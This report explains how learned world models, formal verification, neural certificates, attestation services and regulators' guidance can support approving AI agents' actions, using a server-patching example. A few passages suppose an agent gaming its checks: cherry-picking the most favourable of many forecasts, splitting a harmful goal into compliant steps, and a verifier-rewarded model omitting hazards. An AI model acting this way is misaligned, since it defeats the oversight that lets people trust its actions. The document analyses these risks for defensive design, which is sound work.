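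Sifakis also doubts that world models solve the problem. He thinks they are unlikely to learn the dynamic properties of objects from images alone. Even with an accurate prediction of what might happen, someone still has to decide what the agent should do, which includes weighing one goal against another.

Sifakis's standard for safety-critical work is a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour. He is right that testing alone can't establish a rate that low, and calibration doesn't change this. By the earlier rule of 3/n, it would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the standard.

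The decision table relies on the exact check, rather than a learned model, to secure invariant goals. The solver has already proved the rule about three servers, but "demand never exceeds capacity" is harder because customers control demand. Sifakis wants planners that preserve the invariants whatever the environment does, but he notes that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. And if demand has no upper limit, no plan can guarantee that it stays within capacity.

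The company can change the system so that the goal is within its control. It could add a gate that turns away requests beyond the capacity of the working servers and shows a "try again shortly" page. Assuming that the gate works, the solver could then prove that the servers never receive more than they can handle, so Plan A would pass again, even by day.

The forecast would now estimate how many customers the gate would turn away. By day, with one server out, that is about 7.6 requests a second, or 2.6% of the total. At night, it is about one request every five minutes. The approver would still choose plan B.

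## Proving something about the learned model itself

A record of past errors covers only the kinds of case already seen, and approvers often have to judge a plan nobody has tried. Some researchers therefore want proofs about the predictive model as well as about the plan. If engineers could prove that a plan has at most a 0.5% chance of causing an outage in the model, and that the model stays close to the real system, they would have a limit on the real risk, even for a new plan. Verifiers can already produce the first proof for small models, but there is no general method for the second.

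### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues give the best-known version of this idea, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, in the mathematical sense described earlier; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

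The specification can tolerate some risk. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, gives an example that amounts to

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not be if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

To evaluate this, the verifier needs two predictions from the model for the same circumstances, one with the agent acting and one without. In the server example, an outage that would have happened anyway wouldn't count against the agent.

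Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and only the top three levels give what they consider strong guarantees. Level 9, for instance, requires an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the bound must be certain to hold in the model.

On the 0-to-5 scale for world models mentioned earlier, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expects probabilistic programs written by language models to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world, a standard few useful rules about outages could meet.

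At every other level, the guarantee is only as good as the model. If a verifier used the model that underestimates the spread of night-time demand, its proof about plan B would be valid but would greatly understate the real risk.

### Carrying a proof over to the real system

How far the real risk can be from the proved one depends on how much the model's predictions differ from reality at each step. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a command can only succeed or time out, and the model gives a timeout a 2.0% chance when the true figure is 2.1%, the distance is 0.001.

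Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution for the next state is within distance e of the true one. The plan has H steps, and the model and the real system start in the same state. We want to compare the chance of an event, such as an outage, in the model and in reality.

For each k from 0 to H, let run k be an H-step run that uses the real system for the first k steps and the model for the rest. Run 0 uses only the model, and run H uses only the real system. Let pₖ be the chance of an outage in run k.

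Runs k − 1 and k differ only in how they produce the state after step k. Before that, both use the real system, and afterwards both use the model. Once we fix everything up to and including step k, the chance of an outage is therefore the same in both, and it is some number between 0 and 1. Drawing the state from two distributions that are at most e apart can change the average of that number by at most e. So

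|pₖ − pₖ₋₁| ≤ e for each k, and therefore |p_H − p₀| ≤ H × e.

If the proved risk is 0.5%, the plan has 20 steps and e is 0.001, the true risk can be as high as 0.5% + 20 × 0.1% = 2.5%. Most of that comes from possible error in the model, so even a plan of the same length with a proved risk of zero could fail 2% of the time.

The bound is fairly tight. If the model leaves out a crash that has a 0.001 chance of happening at each step, independently of the other risks, the true risk is 2.47%. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote, with a similar calculation, that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 20 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is 98.0%.

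Long plans and strict limits both require a much smaller e. Over 1,000 steps, an e of 0.001 gives H × e = 1, so the bound doesn't limit the risk. Guaranteeing a risk below 1 in 10,000 over 20 steps would require an e below 0.000005, even if the model predicted no harm.

### Why e is hard to establish

The most direct way to estimate e is to try each action many times. Suppose the model predicts that a certain command never times out. By the 3/n rule used earlier for clean rollouts, it takes about 3,000 trials without a timeout to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.001, and 600,000 to show that it is below 0.000005. If an event happens about half the time, engineers need about 960,000 trials to estimate its probability to within 0.001 with the same confidence.

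Those figures are for one action in one state. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, 95% confidence in all of them at once requires about 9,900 trials for each combination instead of 3,000, or nearly 10 million in total.

The proof above makes this slightly easier. The mixed runs use the real system before the step being compared, so the model's errors matter only in states that the real system reaches while it carries out the plan. Engineers can also use the average error over those states instead of the largest error. But the records come from earlier plans, and a new plan may lead to states that they barely cover. The average error from the earlier runs is little help in estimating the model's error in those states.

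Where there are no data, any e up to 1 is consistent with the records. For an action such as deleting the live customer database, nobody can run 3,000 trials to collect the data. Getting a smaller e therefore requires an assumption, such as that the live database behaves like the test copy.

Total variation can also be too strict. If the model predicts demand of exactly 290 requests a second and the real figure is 290.1, the distance is 1, the largest possible, although the difference is harmless. One remedy is to compare only what the specification mentions, such as whether demand is above 300. This groups many real states into one, which can introduce a different error.

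### Abstraction error

Suppose a model of the website during the day has only two states, "demand at or below 300" and "demand above 300". Demand of 240 and 299 both belong to the first state. If the correlation between demand in consecutive steps is 0.9, the chance of exceeding 300 at the next step is less than 1 in 50,000 from 240 and about 0.44 from 299. The model has to use one probability for both. If it uses the average, 0.22, it is wrong by 0.22 in each case, and the bound becomes useless after five steps.

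Abstraction error is this kind of difference between how a simplified state behaves and how the real states it stands for behave. Narrower ranges of demand would reduce the error but slow the proof, as with smaller regions in the kitchen model described earlier. Researchers measure the error with bisimulation metrics, which compare states by the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards that follow.

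Delgrange wants an agent to measure its world model's abstraction error while learning the model, and he cites two of his own studies, from 2022 and 2023, as evidence that this is possible. With this approach, a verifier can approximately check a neural network's behaviour on the simplified model. He points out that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the agent has explored every state.

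In his example of how this can fail, a warehouse delivery agent trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut that seems to offer a higher reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. The model's average error in the corridor could be tiny and would not reveal this mistake. Delgrange proposes that the agent update its error estimate as it gathers data, treat poorly explored routes as uncertified, and plan less far ahead where the estimate is large.

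### Verifying while the agent learns

Updating the model can invalidate earlier proofs, so Delgrange wants verification to continue throughout learning. If the margin by which the agent meets its specification becomes too small, the verifier could reject an update or have the agent collect more data.

The best-developed starting point is safe policy improvement, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The method keeps every model consistent with the data and changes the policy only if the new policy is at least as good under all of them. Suppose the warehouse agent delivers safely in 95% of runs through the main corridor. Under three plausible models, the figure for the shortcut is 99%, 98% and 90%. The method rejects the shortcut because the third figure is below 95%, even though the average is above it. It would accept the shortcut if none of the models included forklifts.

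Delgrange also wants to derive the agent's reward from a formal rule, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". In ordinary temporal logic, a rule can depend on events arbitrarily far in the future, so finite experience may not show whether the agent satisfies it. Some logics give distant events less weight, and agents can learn to satisfy rules written in them with a predictable amount of data.

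He proposes a loop between a language model and a verifier for unfamiliar surroundings. When a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model revises the specification and writes a small program describing the new situation. The verifier, a probabilistic model checker, tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model corrects the program, the agent uses it to act, and the new observations start another round. The verifier's results could also serve as a reward for training the language model.

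That reward could backfire, because a program with no forklifts in it is easier to verify than an accurate one, and a language model trained to pass the check might learn to leave them out. Only the observations at the end of each round can reveal the omission. In the tests by Djaffal and colleagues described earlier, nearly all the generated models ran, but most didn't match their references. Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors in the abstraction or specification may grow.

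His paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments. The table separates the results it cites from its proposals.

| Part of the agenda | Existing results | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from formal rules | Some logics allow efficient learning | Combine them with learned world models |
| Abstraction error | Learned models with measured error, often under fixed conditions | Update the measurement as the agent explores |
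| Verification during learning | Safe policy improvement in small problems with recorded data, and theorems that extend it to neural networks | Practical algorithms that also plan with the world model |
| Models generated under a verifier's guidance | Early work on language models that write formal task descriptions and on world models made of programs | A complete loop that works in unfamiliar surroundings |

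### Neural certificates

A verifier may be unable to examine every possible future of a model, even when the model is accurate. A certificate avoids this problem by reducing a claim about the whole future to a condition on single steps.

Suppose a household robot is moving along a corridor with stairs at one end. At each step, it moves one pace away from the stairs with probability 2/3 or one pace towards them with probability 1/3. It starts ten paces away, and the corridor is long enough to ignore the other end. We want to limit the chance that it falls, however long it keeps moving.

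Let x be the robot's distance from the stairs, and take the function V(x) = (1/2)ˣ. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at the stairs, where x is 0. From anywhere else, its average value after one step is

(2/3) × V(x + 1) + (1/3) × V(x − 1) = (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2) × V(x) = V(x).

So the average never rises. It begins at (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and every run that ends in a fall contributes a value of 1 to it. The chance of ever falling therefore can't exceed 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, and we showed this by checking one equation, without simulating any runs.

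A real robot has many more variables, and nobody could guess a suitable formula. Engineers can instead train a neural network to act as V, penalizing it wherever its average value rises or its value at an unsafe state is below 1. Training tests only a sample of states, so a verifier must then check the conditions everywhere. Any state where they fail becomes a new training example. In a second *Safeguarded AI* thesis from May 2026, Ammann says neural certificates are appealing because they leave the difficult search to AI while a small, trusted program does the checking. A faulty certificate may waste time, but the checking program should reject it.

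The checker still relies on the model's probabilities. If the robot really moves towards the stairs with probability 0.4, the average of V grows by 10% at each step and the certificate is invalid. The true chance of a fall is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%, nearly 18 times the certified limit. Delgrange notes that current methods for verifying during training, including neural certificates, need an accurate model of the relevant dangers, need to know the system's full dynamics, or don't work on large problems. Approvers turn to learned models because they lack this knowledge of the dangers and dynamics.

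### Can a model of the open world be both safe and useful?

Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a model outside a few well-understood settings. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he says, it would be hard to give software accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In one of his examples, the Perseverance lander on Mars, the guarantee covered errors in the onboard program but not the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer.

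*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's authors, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof that covers every possibility in the model also covers reality. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting state.

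The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone can find an overapproximation narrow enough to be useful. In the server example, letting demand take any value was sound but ruled out both patching plans, while demand on the day of a giveaway could exceed the limits that allowed plan B. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful, sound versions are feasible "risible".

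People are particularly hard to model this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to cover each one. This works if the system's safety doesn't depend on what people choose to do, as with the gate that turns away requests beyond the servers' capacity. It works badly for a chatbot that must never persuade anyone to harm themselves. If the set includes a person who might react badly to any reply, no reply can be proved safe, but if that person is left out, the proof doesn't cover them.

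The same difficulty appears in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues list screening DNA orders as an application, and the world model for it would have to relate molecular structures to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the kind of biological modelling some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in three ways. First, the model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, any other approach to safety also makes assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model.

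The last argument seems weaker than the other two. An AI only needs to predict the results of one plan to do damage, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit. Writing down assumptions helps because people can then check them, but it doesn't make them true.

Run-time monitoring is one way to check them. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can detect when it isn't, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee. The critic who called the claim risible disagrees, saying that monitoring is an excellent idea but that a real guarantee would make it pointless. A monitor detects a model error only after something unexpected has happened, so it can't protect against an irreversible step.

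Shorter guarantees also help. In a version of the Simplex design described earlier, the verifier proves only that a backup controller can still recover after the next step or two. If e is 0.001, two steps add at most 0.2% to the proved risk. Ten two-step periods in a row can still add up to 2%, but the agent observes the real state between periods and can stop if the model seems wrong.

For some purposes, a model without a guarantee is good enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The contact between ball and soft rubber was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, although nobody had certified a limit on the simulator's error. That is acceptable in table tennis because a bad prediction loses only one point.

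### A research programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas in the sources considered here is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (*Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*). Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only after checking a proof that the AI met its specification. AI systems would help experts write the world model, search for the proof and train a controller that was easier to verify. People would audit every change to the world model and the specification.

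The 2024 thesis divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. Dalrymple's political aim was to persuade scientists around the world that this approach could make powerful AI safe in less than 15 years while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Competing developers might then have good reason to agree to use gatekeepers.

By November 2025, Dalrymple had decided to stop the machine-learning part. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he would more likely than not have chosen none of the teams applying for its second phase. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities needed anyway.

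Ammann, now the programme's director, explains in the May 2026 thesis that £18m intended for machine learning, about 30% of the total, has gone to the tools instead. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

The change postpones the problem that critics consider hardest. A program's code largely determines what it will do, so a formal model of software can be much more accurate than a model of a power grid or a patient. The change doesn't show that the original approach failed, since ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before its main phase began.

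Software verification also has a better record. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The main difficulty has been that the effort needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the system, but she expects AI to reduce that effort. Critics and supporters also agree most about software verification. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, although he thinks it can't replace other safety research and wouldn't be competitive as a substitute for general AI.

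Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the open internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now use. Even this firewall would depend on a model of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their components.

Ammann's thesis still includes neural certificates and physical systems among its longer-term goals, but the programme is due to end in 2027. If the programme succeeds, a company like the one with four servers may get firewalls and patching tools that come with proofs. The company will probably still have to forecast tomorrow's traffic with a learned model whose e someone has to estimate.

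## Who vouches for the forecast

Whoever estimates that error makes a claim that others will rely on. An auditor can check an agent's conduct fairly easily by comparing a log of its actions with a written policy. Confirming that the chance of an overload tonight is 0.2% instead requires evidence that this traffic model gives sound probabilities for these servers at this time of night. Someone has to collect that evidence and vouch for it.

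### Permissions and the validity of the model

Stanford HAI bases much of its July 2026 brief on this difference. Until now, AI rules have mostly covered what a system generates and which actions it may take. The brief adds a third concern, the validity of the learned environment, because an error in that environment can spread to every system trained in it, every certificate based on it and every decision made with it.

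In one of its examples, a driving model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in the model learns to drive too fast on wet roads, then scores well because the test uses the same model. The car might have permission to drive in the rain and always stay within the speed limit, so checking its permissions wouldn't reveal the problem.

Engineers had to validate simulators long before anyone trained one on data. A reviewer can inspect the objects and rules that people put into a conventional simulator by hand, but has to depend much more on tests when the model is learned. Stanford HAI considers current benchmarks inadequate for safety-critical use, so it wants NIST, the US standards institute, to develop shared evaluation methods. Until those exist, it wants existing safety rules to keep requiring field tests.

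The brief sorts world models into renderers that produce images, simulators that predict behaviour, and planners that choose actions. Stanford HAI advises regulators against writing stricter rules for planners, because developers increasingly combine all three in one network and could easily game a threshold set for one category. It wants safeguards to depend on how a model is used. For example, the server company would need hardly any evidence that its traffic model is accurate to use it to pick a quiet hour for a staff meeting, but much more to use it to decide when to take a server out of service.

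The brief also calls for independent parties to run the tests and choose the conditions. A city buying a self-driving shuttle can't stage rare accidents on its streets, so it has to rely on simulation. The most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, since it includes details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. If the city can't examine that simulator, it may not be able to tell whether the shuttle is robust or does well only in conditions the vendor chose.

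Fei-Fei Li, one of the brief's authors, is chief executive of World Labs, which builds world models, and the three categories come from her post on the company's blog. Stanford HAI has also received money from Nvidia and Google. The brief discloses all of this. These interests are a reason to be cautious about its optimism, its call for public spending on shared data and its view that rigid regulation would be premature. They give less reason to doubt its call for independent testing, because such testing would probably make world models harder to sell.

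### From an argument to a list of requirements

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, also from July 2026, turns the brief's argument into requirements and adds them to the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a framework for design, contracts, audits and incident investigations. The framework isn't law, but a company could write its requirements into a contract.

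Stanford Law School applies the requirements when a system's output controls machinery, guides a safety decision or serves as evidence for a certificate that others depend on. The deployer must then validate the learned environment for that use before trusting the system. A system trained in simulation also needs real-world validation before deployment, and it must behave safely in conditions that the simulation left out or got wrong.

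The deployer must keep a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. The record also has to identify the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer and every human intervention. Without version numbers, nobody can tell which record of past errors applies to a forecast. If the server company retrains its traffic model every Sunday, for example, Monday's forecast comes from a different model than the one the engineers tested on Friday.

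Stanford Law School's claim that these principles settle which evidence suffices seems too strong, since its post sets no error limits or minimum number of tests and acknowledges that the science of evaluation is incomplete. The post's closing questions are more useful to an approver. They include where the model stops being reliable, who approved the evidence, and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate.

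### What aviation and nuclear regulators ask for

American aircraft rules already cover learned components because they apply to all equipment. The rules require any system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, according to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA says that industry lacks a method for showing this when a system has learned its task, since conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

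The FAA roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps adapting, and calls for separate ways of assuring each. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the roadmap's warning that adaptation can degrade performance and weaken the original safety case. A traffic model that updates itself every night would raise this concern, even if the company had tested the first version thoroughly.

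Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance". This is a planned process for showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Developers must define the conditions in which the learned component will operate. They must also record data for monitoring safety in service and investigating accidents.

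Issue 2 also limits how much can depend on a learned component. EASA grades aircraft components downwards from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. It said it would initially accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It isn't obvious which kind of learning a world model uses. Nobody labels the recordings it learns from, which suggests unsupervised learning, but at each step the recording contains a correct answer, namely what happened next.

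Defining the operating conditions may be difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes a framework for writing them.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This standard would be useful outside aviation too. Under it, a traffic model used only to suggest quiet hours needs little evidence if engineers independently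 establish that each one is safe, but much more if they rely on its forecast to decide. The same reasoning supports basing the final decision on a validated reference, as GURU does.

Nuclear regulation has fewer documents specific to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of gaps in its rules in October 2024. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis says the review found existing rules flexible enough for many uses of AI. The agency was still considering more specific requirements. Dennis's *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (September 2025) presents the status of that work and recommendations on whether to develop AI guidance. NRC web pages now often use "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", which affects searches for later documents.

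Grosvenor and colleagues interpret the gap assessment to mean that physics-based models are expected in safety-significant roles. They also claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" the division of authority used in GURU. In their introduction, they more carefully describe the documents behind this claim as including a gap assessment, a proposed rule, concept papers and roadmaps. The table separates binding rules from the other documents.

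| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft rules (14 CFR parts 23, 25, 27 and 29) | Binding | Intended function and unacceptable hazards, for any equipment |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Binding, with duties phased in | AI in general, applied alongside aviation law |
| NRC's existing regulations | Binding | Nuclear safety, whether or not a system uses AI |
| EASA notice 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposal | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
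| NRC's Part 57, 2026 | Proposed rule | Microreactors, including autonomous operation, as Grosvenor and colleagues describe it |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2, March 2024 | Guidance, not definitive | Learning assurance for assistance and human-AI teaming |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Draft, comments closed in August | Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
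| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Plan | Principles and next steps |
| NRC gap assessment, October 2024 | Assessment | Where existing rules may fall short |

The European specifications may take some time. The November notice is only the first part of a two-stage proposal, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). For now, manufacturers have to meet binding rules about the result, while most of the advice on how to show that a learned component meets them is still in draft.

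### Asking outside authorities to confirm the facts

Some of what an approver needs to know is already settled, and someone other than the agent can confirm it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring such confirmation before any high-risk action. It compares this with prescribing a controlled drug, where society requires a valid licence, a patient record and a check for drug interactions but doesn't monitor the doctor's reasoning.

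In his design, the agent can plan as it likes but can't carry out the action itself. It follows these steps:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central program, the hub, returns a random identifier and a list of facts that need confirmation.
2. The agent asks a separate service about each fact. The service signs its answer, the identifier and an expiry time with a key that the agent doesn't have.
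3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses the action unless the rule allows it.
4. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission. It adds the decision to a log in which any later alteration would show.

Before an agent releases new software, the rule might require passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewer approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious security flaws. The identifier stops the agent from reusing last week's test results. So far, the evidence for the design is a proof-of-concept program and worked examples.

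Attestation and forecasting catch different mistakes. Suppose an agent plans to delete a company's old customer database after moving the data to a new machine. A backup service can confirm that last night's backup finished and that a trial restoration worked. A forecast would be a poor substitute for that confirmation. But if an accounting program reads the old database once a quarter, the deletion would ruin the next quarterly report even if every required confirmation were true. A model trained on a year of access records might predict this problem.

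Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges three limits. A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false, as when a backup service reports success after saving an empty file. A statement that was true when signed can also become false before the agent acts. If a fact becomes false about once every 1,000 hours on average, a five-minute expiry leaves about a 1 in 12,000 chance that it has changed, while a one-day expiry leaves about a 2.4% chance. Finally, an agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that each meet their conditions. A forecast of the whole plan is more likely to catch this.

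An approver could extend the scheme to the forecast. The team that maintains the traffic model would sign each forecast, the model's version and the date of its last test. A separate monitor would confirm that current conditions fall within the tested range. The agent then couldn't edit the forecast or use an untested version of the model. It could still request 20 forecasts and submit the most favourable one, so the service would also have to log every request. A reviewer could then establish where the forecast came from, though the forecast could still be wrong.

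### The file an approver should demand

The approver can collect this evidence in one file before deciding. The table shows what such a file might contain for plan B, which patches the four servers at night. The entries are invented, but the figures match the earlier example.

| Item | Entry for plan B |
|---|---|
| Rules checked | At least three servers in service, and no patching of a server in service. The solver found no violation in any of the six states. |
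| Assumptions | Each server handles 100 requests a second. A server returns to service when the agent sends the command. Demand stays constant during each step. |
| Model version | Traffic model 14, trained on records up to 30 September, starting from the 1 a.m. monitor reading |
| Validity range | Ordinary weeknights from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., with three or four servers running. Not tested during giveaways. |
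| Past forecast errors | On 99 held-out nights, 90 errors were no larger than 50 requests a second. The model has never faced a night-time overload. |
| Forecast and alternatives | Overload risk of 0.002 by night, and between 0.37 and 0.84 by day. Waiting another day leaves the security flaw open. |
| Decision | Approved until 5 a.m. The agent must take a new reading before each server and wait if demand is above 250. |
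| Responsible people | The engineer on duty for the decision, the head of data for the model, and the operations manager for the rules |

Someone needs to check each assumption. The second one fails if the command can time out, and a reader couldn't tell that from a file that listed only "passed" and "0.2%".

The entry on past errors also gives the approver a reason for caution, since 99 nights provide little evidence about an event to which the model gives a 1-in-500 chance. The limit of 250 partly compensates for this by making the decision depend more on a current reading and less on the estimated probability of a rare event.

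After the plan runs, the company should add the result and any departures from the plan to the file. It should also keep the files of refused plans so that an auditor can check whether the approver was too cautious.

Requiring a full file for every lookup an agent makes would be excessive. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on AI, and the same principle would work here. A program could fill in most of the file for routine plans, and a person would need to read it only when the action is irreversible or the forecast falls outside the model's tested range.

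### Who answers for harm that broke no rule

A permitted plan can still do damage, and the agent can't be held accountable for the damage. The FAA says that AI "is not accountable for anything" and assigns accountability to its designer and maintainer unless the law places it elsewhere. The FAA also says that responsibility moves from the operator to the designer as automation takes over a task. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA keeps the user accountable while the user oversees the system and can override it, but leaves open what should happen once a system has full authority.

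Stanford HAI lists facts that could help divide responsibility, including whether the deployer used the model outside the setting in which it was tested, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the hardware supplied data that the model couldn't handle. A file like the one above would show at least the first two. It is much less certain how courts will divide responsibility, but they have good reasons to treat some cases differently.

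The simplest case is a harm that the forecast predicted. If the engineer approves plan A by day despite a risk of at least 0.37, the fact that it passed the check is no defence, because the check did not cover demand. The engineer may still have had a good reason. If attackers were already exploiting the security flaw, accepting a probable overload could be better than waiting until night. The file should include that reason, written before anyone knew the result.

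A plan's failure after a reassuring forecast doesn't by itself prove that anyone was at fault. A risk of 0.002 means an overload about once in 500 such nights. Two overloads in the first ten nights, however, would suggest that the forecast was wrong. Assuming the nights are independent, the chance of at least two is below 1 in 5,000 if the true risk is 0.002, but about 23% if it is 0.09. The head of data should then explain why testing missed the error. If the engineer had used the model during a giveaway, outside its stated range, most of the responsibility would be the engineer's.

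A company might also have no forecast. If only a written warning could make it liable, it would have a reason to avoid forecasting. It should therefore be liable for harm that a reasonable forecast would have predicted, given the stakes and the cost of forecasting. If an overload costs $5,000, plan A by day has an expected loss of at least $1,850, which would have justified an hour of an engineer's time to look at past traffic.

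That standard is fair only if it is applied using the models and records that a careful company would have used at the time, not ones chosen in hindsight. After an accident, someone can nearly always find a model that would have predicted it. If 50 models each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless plans, there is a 92% chance that at least one would flag any given harmless plan.

Naming a responsible person can also be unfair to that person. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the expected role is realistic. If an engineer has 60 plans to approve in an hour, no access to the model's error record and no power to delay a patch, the engineer is there mainly to take the blame. The managers who designed the job should answer for those approvals.

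The company that ran the plan should usually be the first to answer to customers. It can see the file and choose the traffic model, which customers can't do, and it can seek compensation from a supplier that overstated the model's validity range. Within the company, whoever maintains the rules also has a duty to write a new one after the first accident. Nobody may have thought of the accounting program that needed the old database before it was deleted. But if another agent then deletes a database that the same program uses, the company can no longer say that it had no reason to write a rule.
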